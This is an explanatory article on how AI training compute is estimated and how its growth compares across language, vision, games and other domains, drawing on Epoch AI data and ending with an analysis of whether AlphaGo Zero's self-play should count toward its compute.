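# How training compute has grown in language, vision, games, speech and biology models

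## How training compute is measured and compared across domains

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a machine learning model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines a FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store decimals. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) instead measures the speed of a chip. Researchers write these large counts in powers of ten, so 7e18 means 7 followed by 18 zeros. A small image classifier from 2010 took around 1e15 FLOP to train, while Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, took about 5e26.

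Training compute is an attractive measure because it applies to every field of application, or domain. A Go program's playing strength and a speech recognizer's error rate have no common scale, but the compute used to train both systems can be counted in FLOP. Most of what is known about growth by domain comes from one database, owned by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. The database began as the dataset of 123 models behind *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) and now holds more than 3,700 models.

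A model's training compute figure covers only its final training run. Developers usually train many trial versions first to choose settings, but papers rarely report that work, so Sevilla and colleagues left it out. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs of released models made up only about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Those shares may not hold for labs that build protein or speech models.

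### Estimating a model's compute

Some developers publish a model's total training compute. For other models, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, describes two main methods of estimating it. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a paper gives enough detail, because the other method usually requires guessing how busy the chips were.

Counting starts with the forward pass, in which one training example goes through the network. Each connection costs one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about twice as many operations as there are connections. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the network, at about twice the cost of the forward pass. That makes six operations per connection. For a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the rule becomes:

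compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, the examples are tokens (words or pieces of words), and an epoch is one pass through the dataset. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, so the compute estimate includes only the parameters in that part.

The training compute of the original Transformer, which Google researchers described in 2017, can be estimated layer by layer. The model has six encoder-decoder pairs, each with three attention sublayers that take about 2.6e6 FLOP per token apiece and two fully connected sublayers that take about 1.7e7 each. The six pairs together take about 2.5e8 FLOP per token. A final layer, which scores 30,000 vocabulary items, adds 6.1e7, so a forward pass takes 3.1e8 FLOP per token. The researchers trained the model for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens,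 or 7.5 billion tokens in all, so the total is 7.5e9 × 3 × 3.1e8 = 6.97e18 FLOP.

The short formula, with the Transformer's reported 213 million parameters, gives 9.6e18 FLOP. That is too high because about 62 million of those parameters are in embedding tables, where the program looks up values and does almost no arithmetic. Excluding them gives 6.8e18. Epoch AI's list of notable models has 7.4e18, so estimates differ a little even for a well-documented model.

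The second method works from hardware:

compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves. Runs fall short of peak speed because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI puts utilization at 30–50% for large runs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models.

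OpenAI disclosed that training iGPT-L, a version of its image-generating model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 peaks at 1.25e14 FLOP/s, and 30% utilization. With 86,400 seconds in a day, this gives 2,500 × 1.25e14 × 0.3 × 86,400 = 8.1e21 FLOP. Assuming 50% utilization instead would give 1.35e22 FLOP, less than twice as much. The number format can matter more. MedBERT, a medical model, was trained for a week on one V100, but its developers did not report the arithmetic precision or whether they used the chip's faster tensor cores. Epoch AI estimates that this could change the figure fourfold.

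Epoch AI gives each estimate a confidence label, which stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a lab's own statement that it used 30,000 H100 chips for 45 days supports a Confident estimate, while an engineer's remarks on a podcast would make it Likely. GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP is Speculative, because Epoch AI had only secondhand reports of the hardware and duration. When it lacks even secondhand reports, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute by comparing a model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known.

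An error of a factor of 31 makes a comparison between two particular models unreliable. It affects a growth rate less, since random errors tend to average out and a constant bias shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. A bias that changes over time would distort the growth rate, for instance if developers disclose less each year and analysts consistently guess low for the newest models. Epoch AI assumes that its estimates are unbiased, but this is hard to check for the models where it matters most.

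### From estimates to a growth rate

To get a growth rate, analysts plot the logarithm of training compute against publication date and fit a straight line:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × year

The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, per year. Raising 10 to the power b gives the annual growth factor, and from that comes the doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / log (annual growth factor)

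Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth over a decade. Compute that grows 4x a year doubles every 6 months, which gives 20 doublings in ten years. Doubling every 4.8 months gives 25, and the five extra doublings mean 32 times as much growth.

| Annual growth | Doubling time (months) | OOMs per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0x | 6.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 million times |
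| 4.4x | 5.6 | 0.64 | 2.7 million times |
| 4.7x | 5.4 | 0.67 | 5.3 million times |
| 5.0x | 5.2 | 0.70 | 9.8 million times |
| 5.7x | 4.8 | 0.75 | 34 million times |
| 9.5x | 3.7 | 0.98 | 6.0 billion times |

Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes a constant growth rate. Epoch AI tested this assumption on notable models from 2010 to May 2024 by comparing the straight line with a line with a bend, a line with a jump and a curve that steepens without limit. None of these fit reliably better than the straight line, although the data could not rule out an acceleration. For the very largest models, a line with a bend around 2018 fit better.

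### Which models are in the sample

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* defines a model as notable if it meets any one of these criteria: a state-of-the-art result, more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, historical significance, or a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars (or 1% of the costliest model to date, if that is more). Staff can also admit comparable models at their discretion. The citation threshold used to be 1,000, and Epoch AI's description of the database still gives that figure. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, 1,128 of 3,731 models meet a notability criterion and 1,429 have a compute figure.

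Epoch AI considers its database most thorough for language and vision, with 1,801 language models and 536 vision models developed since 2018 as of June 2026. Coverage is likely worse for audio generation and other specialized domains. Small models are missing most often. At thresholds far below the largest training runs, such as 1e23 FLOP, Epoch AI thinks the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections. Sevilla and colleagues considered how such gaps affect a trend. If small models are missing evenly from every year, adding them would lower the trend line without changing its slope. But obscure recent papers are easier to find than obscure old ones, so a larger sample would probably add more small models in recent years than in earlier ones, which would flatten the line. They expected this for the decades before 2010, though the same could happen in any domain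 where record-keeping improved.

Domain labels also make comparison difficult because a model may have several. GPT-4 is labeled Multimodal, Language and Vision. Reka Core, a 2024 model, has those labels plus Video and Speech. Counting a model under every label adds GPT-4 to the vision trend at 2.1e25 FLOP, while keeping only single-label models removes it from both the language and vision trends.

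Epoch AI includes a pretrained base model's compute in the total for any model built on it. LLaVA-OV-72B, labeled Multimodal and Vision, is therefore listed at 3.0e24 FLOP, the same as Qwen2-72B, the language model it is built on. Nearly all of that compute went into learning text. The rule works well for measuring what it took to produce a system, but is less suited to measuring how fast vision research itself is scaling up. For a similar reason, Epoch AI excluded models fine-tuned from a base model from an analysis of the largest models since 2018. Game systems also raise the question of whether the games a program plays against itself count as part of its training.

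### The all-domain baseline

Epoch AI's regression across all domains covers 428 notable models from 2010 to September 2025. It gives growth in training compute of 4.7x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. Publication date accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute (R² = 0.60). The interval describes uncertainty about the growth rate, and individual models vary far more widely. In November 2022, for example, DeepMind published Mogrifier RLSTM, a language model that took 1.4e17 FLOP to train, and OpenAI released GPT-3.5, which took 2.6e24 FLOP, more than 18 million times as much.

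Epoch AI's headline growth rate for the same analysis is 4.4x a year, while the regression table gives 4.7x. The two are compatible because 4.4 lies inside the interval for the 4.7x estimate, but over a decade they differ by almost a factor of two. The headline matches the rate from the 2022 study, so it may be older than the regression table. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, reports growth of 5x a year since 2020, but only for frontier language models, so it cannot be used to choose between the two rates. The 4.7x figure is the better baseline for comparing domains because it comes with a stated sample and an interval.

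Language models dominate the "all domains" baseline in recent years. Of the 76 entries in the list dated 2024 or 2025, 66 carry the language label, alone or with other labels. Comparing language with this baseline in those years therefore largely means comparing language with itself, and a small domain can fall behind the baseline even if its own growth has not slowed.

### All models or only the largest

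Epoch AI's analysis of data up to May 2024 found that training compute grew 4.1x a year for all notable models and 5.3x a year for frontier models, those among the ten largest to date when they were released. Epoch AI's documentation is inconsistent about whether the frontier is the ten largest models or the five largest, but this makes little difference, since every cutoff from 5 to 20 gave between 5.2x and 5.4x. Sevilla and colleagues had instead identified large-scale models by how far their compute exceeded that of other models from about the same date. Applied to the newer data, that rule gives 3.7x a year, which would mean that the largest models grew more slowly than notable models overall, rather than faster.

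The trends can differ because a line fitted to all models depends on the mix of large and small ones. Suppose the largest models in a domain grow from 1e20 to 1e23 FLOP in four years, or 5.6x a year, while university projects stay at 1e18. If each group makes up half the sample throughout, the average (on the logarithmic scale) rises by only 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 2.4x a year. If the university projects have disappeared from the sample by the end, the average rises by four orders of magnitude, or 10x a year, even though the largest models grow at the same rate in both cases.

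Language modeling looks something like the case with the disappearing projects. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but that of the ten largest grew about 5.0x a year after mid-2020 (90% interval 3.1x to 7.3x). Epoch AI attributes the slowdown to language models starting from a low base, catching up with the largest models in any domain around 2020, and then having to slow to their pace. Changes in which models are in the sample probably contribute too. In the list of 428 models, those with only the language label ranged from 9.8e14 to 4.8e20 FLOP in 2018 and from 9.0e22 to 3.8e25 FLOP in 2024. The top of the range rose about 80,000-fold and the bottom about 90 million-fold. Researchers still train small language models, but these have stopped qualifying as notable, or Epoch AI has yet to add them.

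The largest models are the better guide to how much compute a domain's leading developers use, but few domains have enough of them. In a domain with only a few dozen models, a running top ten is a large part of the sample, and one or two unusually compute-heavy projects can distort the trend. Even with all domains pooled, including two AlphaGo systems lowered Epoch AI's estimate of frontier growth since 2018 from 4.2x a year to 3.3x.

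## Language and vision grew alike until about 2020, then parted

In an appendix to their 2022 study, Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate growth trends for vision, language and games, and grouped all other domains together. They thought the trends might differ because each domain uses its own network designs, which could benefit more or less from extra compute. Their sample contained 93 models from 2009 to early 2022. Each model had to advance the state of the art and also be notable in some way, such as having more than 1,000 citations, though for models from 2020 onward they had to rely on their own judgment. They excluded models trained with unusually little compute for their date but kept those trained with unusually large amounts. To get intervals for each trend, they refitted it on 1,000 resamples of the data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between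 ½ and 2 to allow for errors.

| Domain | Models | Compute at start and end of trend (FLOP) | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6e14 to 6e21 | 6.0 (5.1 to 7.4) | 4.0x |
| Language | 36 | 1e17 to 2e23 | 4.8 (4.1 to 6.2) | 5.7x |
| Games | 13 | 4e17 to 2e23 | 4.5 (−4.1 to 35.5) | 6.3x |
| Other | 19 | 1e16 to 7e21 | 6.8 (5.8 to 8.2) | 3.4x |

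The interval for games is wide enough to include a decline in compute, so Sevilla and colleagues reported no consistent trend there. The "Other" category combines speech, drawing, robotics, driving, recommendation and multimodal systems, each with fewer than ten models.

They concluded that vision and language had grown at about the same pace as the whole dataset. The two intervals overlap between 5.1 and 6.2 months, but there can be a real difference even when intervals overlap. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the two growth rates are about 1.6 standard errors apart, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. Language may therefore already have been growing faster, but 61 models were too few to be sure. A single straight line from 2009 to 2022 also could not have shown a break in 2020, with only two years of data after it.

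### The largest models in each domain

Epoch AI later looked at the largest models instead of the average ones. It grouped notable models into language, vision, and those labelled as both. It found that the largest language and vision models had similar training compute before 2020. From then on, the largest language models used more compute than the largest standalone vision models.

| Language model | FLOP | Vision model | FLOP | Ratio |
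|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Sep 2016) | 6.6e21 | NASv3 (Nov 2016) | 2.2e21 | 3 |
| T5-11B (Oct 2019) | 3.3e22 | Noisy Student (Nov 2019) | 2.6e22 | 1.3 |
| Minerva (Jun 2022) | 2.7e24 | ViT-22B (Feb 2023) | 1.9e23 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Jul 2024) | 3.8e25 | Movie Gen Video (Oct 2024) | 1.6e24 | 24 |

Before 2020, language and vision models used only roughly similar amounts of training compute, and the lead changed hands. ResNeXt-101 32x48d, an image classifier from May 2018, used 8.7e21 FLOP, about 18 times as much as any language model in the list from that year. By late 2019 the two domains were almost level. Google's chatbot Meena then used 1.1e23 FLOP in January 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in May with 3.1e23 FLOP, 12 times as much as Noisy Student, then the largest vision model. ViT-22B, which Google published almost three years after GPT-3, used less compute than GPT-3.

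Training compute for the largest language models grew about 4.4x a year from T5-11B to Llama 3.1-405B. For the largest vision models, it grew about 2.3x a year from Noisy Student to Movie Gen Video. These rates are calculated from the endpoints alone, not from regressions, so a different choice of models would change them, especially for vision.

Growth rates for earlier years suggest that the gap opened mostly because vision slowed down, while language continued at roughly its old pace. Vision training compute grew about 4.3x a year between Google's unsupervised feature learner of July 2012 (6.0e17 FLOP) and Noisy Student. Language training compute grew about 4.0x a year between DistBelief NNLM in January 2013 (2.6e18 FLOP) and T5-11B. This is consistent with Epoch AI's regression on the ten largest language models, which shows slower growth after mid-2020 than before.

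### Why language pulled ahead

The gap in compute has been measured, though with uncertainty, but the explanations for it are mostly conjecture. They are hard to separate because several things changed at about the same time.

One possibility is that language simply needed more compute to get good results. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, predicted this before the gap opened. They started from earlier measurements of how a model's error falls as its dataset grows:

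error ≈ α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, and α and β are constants for each task. β is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more slowly the error falls as m grows. β was −0.309 for image classification and −0.066 for predicting the next word, so a 10% cut in error takes about 1.4 times as many images but about 5 times as many words. Bigger datasets also need bigger models, which increases the compute further.

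They then chose ambitious accuracy targets for each task, partly by asking experts. To reach them, an image classifier would need 81 times as much data and 12 times as many parameters as the best models of the time. A word-level language model would need 100 times as much data and 23 times as many parameters, starting from a much larger model. On one chip similar to a V100, a single pass through the data would take 84 days for the image classifier and about 31,000 days for the language model. By their per-step figures, those passes would take about 9e19 and 3.4e22 FLOP.

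T5-11B's compute later that year was very close to the language projection, while Noisy Student used nearly 300 times the image projection, partly because image classifiers usually make many passes through their data. But vision developers in 2019 were using as much compute as language developers, so different task requirements do not explain why the gap appeared only in 2020. The language measurements also came from recurrent networks, which transformers were already replacing.

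Epoch AI attributes the growth in language models' training compute to the success of transformers, but did not test this claim. The explanation is plausible because a recurrent network reads a passage one word at a time, while a transformer can process all the words in a training passage at once, which makes it easier to spread the work over many chips. Hestness and colleagues had reported that the language models they studied were hard to train in parallel because they needed so much memory and computation.

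However, vision researchers could use transformers too. In October 2020 Google published ViT-Huge/14, a transformer image classifier that took 4.3e21 FLOP to train, about a sixth of what Noisy Student had used. ViT-G/14 followed in June 2021 with 5.8e22 FLOP. By September 2021 Google's language model FLAN 137B had used 2.0e24 FLOP, 34 times as much as ViT-G/14. Transformers may well have been necessary for training compute in language to grow as it did, but access to them was clearly not enough for vision to keep up.

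Scarce data may have held vision models back, but a lack of labels was probably not the main obstacle. Language models learn by predicting the next word, so they can train on ordinary text without labels. Image classifiers traditionally learned from pictures that people had labeled, and the standard training set, ImageNet, has only 1.3 million of them. Up to 2022, datasets for notable vision models also grew about half as fast as those for language models, at roughly 0.1 orders of magnitude a year against 0.2, though this treats an image and a word as comparable units. But vision researchers found ways to train without labels. Meta's SEER (2021) and DINOv2 (2023) both learned from unlabeled images, yet they took only 1.8e22 and 7.4e21 FLOP to train, less than Noisy Student. If labels had been the main obstacle, training without them would probably have led to at least one much larger model.

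Commercial demand is the remaining possible explanation. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counted 81 models trained with more than 1e23 FLOP. Of these, 69 were language models, 5 were vision-language models, and only 7 were trained without any text. ViT-22B was the only vision model near the frontier that did not generate images. Many of the large language and multimodal models went into products such as ChatGPT, and a company would understandably pay more for a better chatbot than for a better image classifier.

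Chatbot revenue only partly fits the timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than a year after the gap had reached 34-fold with FLAN 137B. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 by 2021, and one outside estimate put GPT-3's training cost at only about $4.6 million, so modest or merely expected sales could have justified the early runs. Chatbot revenue better explains why the gap persisted once the largest runs had become far more expensive.

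### Vision inside multimodal models

Epoch AI puts models labeled as both language and vision in a separate series, so GPT-4 and Grok 4 do not count toward the vision trend. This choice greatly affects how fast vision training compute appears to have grown since Noisy Student.

| Last model in the vision trend | FLOP | Growth since Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B (Feb 2023) | 1.9e23 | 1.8x a year |
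| Movie Gen Video (Oct 2024) | 1.6e24 | 2.3x a year |
| LLaVA-OV-72B (Aug 2024) | 3.0e24 | 2.7x a year |
| Grok 4 (Jul 2025), if every label counts | 5.0e26 | 5.7x a year |

If a model counts in every domain it is labeled with, Grok 4 has the most training compute in both language and vision, so there is no gap between them. On this count, language compute grew 5.4x a year from T5-11B to Grok 4.

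LLaVA-OV-72B shows why that rule is misleading, and why Epoch AI's own series has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Almost all of the model's 3.0e24 FLOP comes from its text-only base model, Qwen2-72B. Its developers added a version of Google's SigLIP image encoder, which Epoch AI lists at 4.9e21 FLOP, about 0.2% of the total. Without LLaVA-OV-72B, the largest entry in the vision series is Movie Gen Video. If video models are also excluded, the largest is still ViT-22B.

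The labels are not very consistent either. Nvidia's three NVLM 72B models also answer questions about images, and Epoch AI lists them at the same 3.0e24 FLOP, but they have the language label, which puts them in the joint series. CLIP and CoCa were both trained on images paired with text, but CLIP is in the joint series and CoCa is in the vision series, where it was the largest model of 2022.

The dates suggest that vision slowed down before multimodal models absorbed it. In April 2022, the largest model labelled as both vision and language was DeepMind's Flamingo, at 2.2e23 FLOP, while Google's language model PaLM took 2.5e24 in the same month. So for roughly the first two years after the split, vision was about ten times behind language, whether or not multimodal models are counted as vision.

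From March 2023, vision is better described as being absorbed into joint models that handle both text and images. GPT-4 became the largest known model that month, and it could take images as input. Epoch AI's list has 13 models in the vision series from 2021, 5 from 2022, 4 from 2023, 2 from 2024 and none from the first nine months of 2025. The joint series has 5 from 2021 and 15 from 2023. The top of the language series shows a similar change, as no model in it up to September 2025 used more compute than Llama 3.1-405B had in July 2024. The largest runs now produce joint models.

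How much of that compute goes into learning from images is unknown. Estimating it would require developers to publish how many image and text tokens a model trained on, and the single total for Grok 4 does not separate the two. If the share is small, as in LLaVA-OV-72B, vision may still be a fairly low-compute field that benefits from being attached to a very large language model.

### Image and video generators

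Models that generate images or video may be missing from the vision trend, because the domain list that Our World in Data uses for Epoch AI's data has separate labels for image generation, video and vision. A generator appears in the vision series only if it also has the vision label, as Movie Gen Video and an early image generator from the University of California, Berkeley do.

Missing compute figures are a bigger problem. Rahman and colleagues thought several image and video generators might be near the compute frontier, but their developers had typically published no training details. Besides the 81 models confirmed to have passed 1e23 FLOP, the team listed another 86 that might have. Image and video generators made up a larger share of these than of the confirmed models.

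Cost estimates are one of the few clues to how much compute recent generators used. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax spent about $18 million on compute to train its video generator Hailuo 02, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. That was about 40% of the company's training compute for 2025. Rahman and colleagues put the cost of 1e23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars, so $18 million would buy very roughly 2e24 to 9e24 FLOP, more than Movie Gen Video used. If generators count as vision models, the largest vision models therefore probably used more compute than the public figures indicate, though still far less than Grok 4.

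Hailuo also brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. The revenue share fits Epoch AI's compute estimate, but this is not independent evidence that demand drives compute, because Epoch AI used the share to check whether the estimate was reasonable. That check assumed that companies spend more on training their commercially important models.

### The language frontier in 2026

In the summary of its main findings, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. "Language" here includes multimodal models such as GPT-4. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew about 4.2x a year, near the bottom of that interval. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI did a similar check by projecting from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release date. Growth of 4x a year gave 1e25 FLOP and 5x gave 3e25, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1e25, falls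 between them.

The 5x figure is probably weak evidence about growth in 2026. Epoch AI updated it in November 2026 and describes the growth since 2020 as roughly 10,000-fold. At 5x a year, that growth would take about 5.7 years, so the trend would end in late 2025. Epoch AI's table of notable models with compute estimates stops even earlier, at Qwen3-Max in September 2025. Epoch AI probably lacks compute estimates for later models or has not refreshed the table. It is less likely to have missed them, because it aims to add major releases to its database within two weeks.

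As of September 2026, the largest known training run was still Grok 4, from July 2025. If the largest runs had kept growing 5x a year, they would have reached about 3e27 FLOP by then. Either growth slowed or the larger runs are not public, and some evidence supports each explanation.

One sign of a slowdown is that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute than that of GPT-4.5 (2.1e26 FLOP), according to Epoch AI. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, attributes the slowdown to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving models. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated for the article that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and did not expect an initial training run of that size until 2027. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, but it also needed them for experiments and for serving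 users. Companies could also get large gains at lower cost from reasoning training, which comes after a model's initial training on text. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, but its table has no figure for GPT-6.

Secrecy is harder to measure. Epoch AI extrapolated from earlier releases that about 30 notable models would have passed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The public table has three: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. When a developer reports no details, Epoch AI can estimate compute from benchmark scores, but only if the relationship between scores and compute is stable. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with a smaller final training run, so the method is likely to be least reliable for the newest models.

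## Game-playing systems and the AlphaGo Zero outlier

Sevilla and colleagues found a wide interval for the doubling time in games, from −4.1 to 35.5 months. As a growth rate, the interval is 0.0 to 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, or from no growth to about 13x a year.

They suggested three possible reasons for the lack of a consistent trend: the data might be too sparse, different games might really be different domains with their own scaling laws, or researchers might not have pushed games forward as systematically as other fields.

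The sample has only 13 systems, which must partly explain why the trend is so uneven. But a larger sample might not have looked much smoother. In Epoch AI's list, training Facebook's poker program Pluribus took 6.6e16 FLOP in July 2019. Three months later, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, took 1.1e23 FLOP, about 1.7 million times as much. Compute did not rise steadily within poker either, since Carnegie Mellon's Libratus had used 5.5e20 FLOP two years before Pluribus.

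Experiments with Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, provide some evidence that games differ in how much compute they need. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play it. The minimum compute for perfect play rose 7x with each step in board size, or about 120,000x from a 3×3 board to a 9×9 one. But a tenfold increase in compute improved play by roughly 500 points on the Elo rating scale on every board. If other games behave like Hex, mixing them would scatter the data points without necessarily hiding a trend.

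It is also plausible that there was no systematic push to scale up game-playing systems. Sevilla and colleagues noted that their sample mixed flagship corporate projects with much more modest ones. Developers have little reason to keep scaling up a program that already beats every human.

### How two Go programs affected the overall trend

AlphaGo is DeepMind's family of programs for the board game Go. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Master then won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned without using any human games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

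AlphaGo Zero came near the end of the period covered by OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, an influential 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They fitted a trend to 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than 11x a year. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven later models and argued that growth had stalled. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017.

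Sevilla and colleagues thought both analyses had mixed two groups of models. Among ordinary models, compute doubled every 4.5 months up to December 2017 and every 4.2 months afterward, so there was no stall. Among unusually large models, a group that began with AlphaGo Fan, the doubling time lengthened from 3.0 months to 8.7. They acknowledged that a single trend that slowed slightly after 2017 could also fit the data.

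The paper also analyzes record-setting models, which used more compute than any model before them. Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the record doubled every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022. Including them slows the trend because they add two very high points near its start. The paper's text gives the slower doubling time as one year, but its table gives 8.5 months. The table's growth rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year matches 8.5 months, so the effect may be smaller than the text suggests. Including the two programs also makes the fit much worse, lowering R² from 0.93 to 0.66.

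### What AlphaGo Zero's training cost

These analyses all put AlphaGo Zero's training compute at a few times 1e23 FLOP. Lyzhov's ratio implies about 2e23, and the dataset behind the 2022 study listed roughly 3.4e23. Epoch AI now lists 6.5e20, about 500 times less than its earlier figure. The difference probably comes from whether AlphaGo Zero's games against itself count as training.

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its neural network took a board position and output a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which explored possible continuations and used the network to evaluate the resulting positions. It then stored the position, the move probabilities from the search and the eventual winner. Gradient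 updates adjusted the network to predict those probabilities and winners, and the improved network played the next games.

The cost of one forward pass follows from the network's design. Nearly all the arithmetic is in identical convolutional layers, each of which applies 256 small filters at all 361 points of the board:

2 × 361 × 3² × 256 × 256 = 4.3e8 FLOP per layer

Forty blocks of two layers each take a total of 3.4e10 FLOP. The paper's methods section describes 39 such blocks after a single opening layer, which gives 3.3e10. Jones gives 2e9 FLOP for a similar network half as deep, compared with 1.7e10 by this method. Jones's figure looks too low, but using it would shrink the estimates for self-play and gradient updates by the same factor.

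The main run lasted 40 days and used 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions each. Training on a position costs as much as three forward passes, so:

gradient updates ≈ 3.1e6 × 2,048 × 3 × 3.4e10 = 6.5e20 FLOP

Over the same 40 days the program played 29 million games. Silver and colleagues do not report their average length, but 200 moves is a reasonable assumption:

self-play ≈ 2.9e7 × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4e10 = 3.2e23 FLOP

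Self-play therefore took almost 500 times as much compute as the gradient updates. Nearly all of this difference came from the search. The program generated about 5.8 billion positions and trained on a similar number, about 6.3 billion counting repeats. But the search used 1,600 forward passes to generate each position, while training on a position took the equivalent of three.

The self-play estimate could be somewhat high because the program resigned most games it was clearly losing, kept part of its search from one move to the next, and could reuse evaluations of positions it reached by different routes. But the estimate leaves out the test matches DeepMind ran every 1,000 updates, in which a new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far. Those matches would have taken about 1.3e22 FLOP, 20 times as much as the gradient updates.

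Hardware gives a rough check on the smaller figure. DeepMind used 64 GPUs for the gradient updates. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the average GPU in 2017 papers at 5.8e12 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, 64 such GPUs would perform about 5e20 FLOP in 40 days.

Epoch AI's figure of 6.5e20 matches the compute for the gradient updates to two digits, so it very likely excludes self-play. This is an inference, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not mention the revision, but it fits the organization's written methods. The *Epoch Database Guide*, from early 2024, tells contributors to calculate unreported compute from GPU-hours or "backpropagation gradient updates". The operation-counting formula likewise covers only passes that go both forward and backward, which leaves out the search.

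### What the lower figure changes

| System | Published | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Jan 2016 | 1.9e21 |
| GNMT | Sep 2016 | 6.6e21 |
| AlphaGo Zero, gradient updates only | Oct 2017 | 6.5e20 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with self-play | Oct 2017 | 3.2e23 |
| AlphaStar | Oct 2019 | 1.1e23 |
| OpenAI Five | Dec 2019 | 6.7e22 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1e23 |

AlphaGo Zero is an outlier only if its training compute includes self-play. Its gradient updates alone used about a third as much compute as AlphaGo Lee and a tenth as much as GNMT, Google's translation model. With self-play included, it used 48 times as much as GNMT and about as much as GPT-3. No model in Epoch AI's list clearly passed that level until AI21 Labs released the language model Jurassic-1-Jumbo (3.7e23 FLOP) in August 2021. Errors in the self-play estimate hardly affect AlphaGo Zero's outlier status, since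 the estimate would have to be about 50 times too high to bring it down to GNMT's level.

If the lower estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute is correct, GPT-3 used about 480 times as much, and the stall Lyzhov described disappears. GNMT would then have held the record for training compute until 2018. From GNMT to GPT-3, compute doubled about every 8 months, which is close to the trend for record-setting models when the two Go programs are excluded.

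OpenAI's fast doubling time depends less on AlphaGo Zero, because compute had already doubled about every 3.5 months between AlexNet, an image classifier from September 2012, and GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system. But if the lower estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute is used, no system would have set a new record in 2017, and an analyst in 2018 might already have noticed a slowdown.

### Whether self-play should count

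The best reason to leave self-play out of the compute count is consistency with other domains. Self-play produces training data, and analysts do not count the work of writing the text that a language model learns from. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games, and counting only gradient updates treats both networks alike.

But DeepMind had to use compute to generate every self-play game, whereas the human games already existed. The self-play data were also better for learning to win. In a smaller three-day run, the self-taught program overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours, even though the human-trained network was better at predicting expert moves. Self-play was also part of the learning process, because each improved network produced the data for the next round.

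Cost estimates also support including self-play in AlphaGo Zero's training compute. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* puts the system's computing cost at about $10 million, including experiments before the final run. Sevilla and colleagues cite another estimate of $35 million. At GPT-3's estimated cost per FLOP, the gradient updates would have cost only about $10,000 and self-play almost $5 million. Chip prices were different in 2017, but not by enough to change the conclusion that self-play accounted for nearly all the cost.

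A measure of how much compute developers use should include self-play. Gradient updates better measure how much training a network received from its data, whatever the source. Reporting both would avoid having to choose between them.

Epoch AI's two estimation methods can also give different results for models trained by self-play. Counting the operations in gradient updates omits the compute used to play the games, whereas estimating from chip time includes it if the same chips ran the games. The choice of method makes little difference for most models, but it could change the estimate for AlphaGo Zero several hundredfold.

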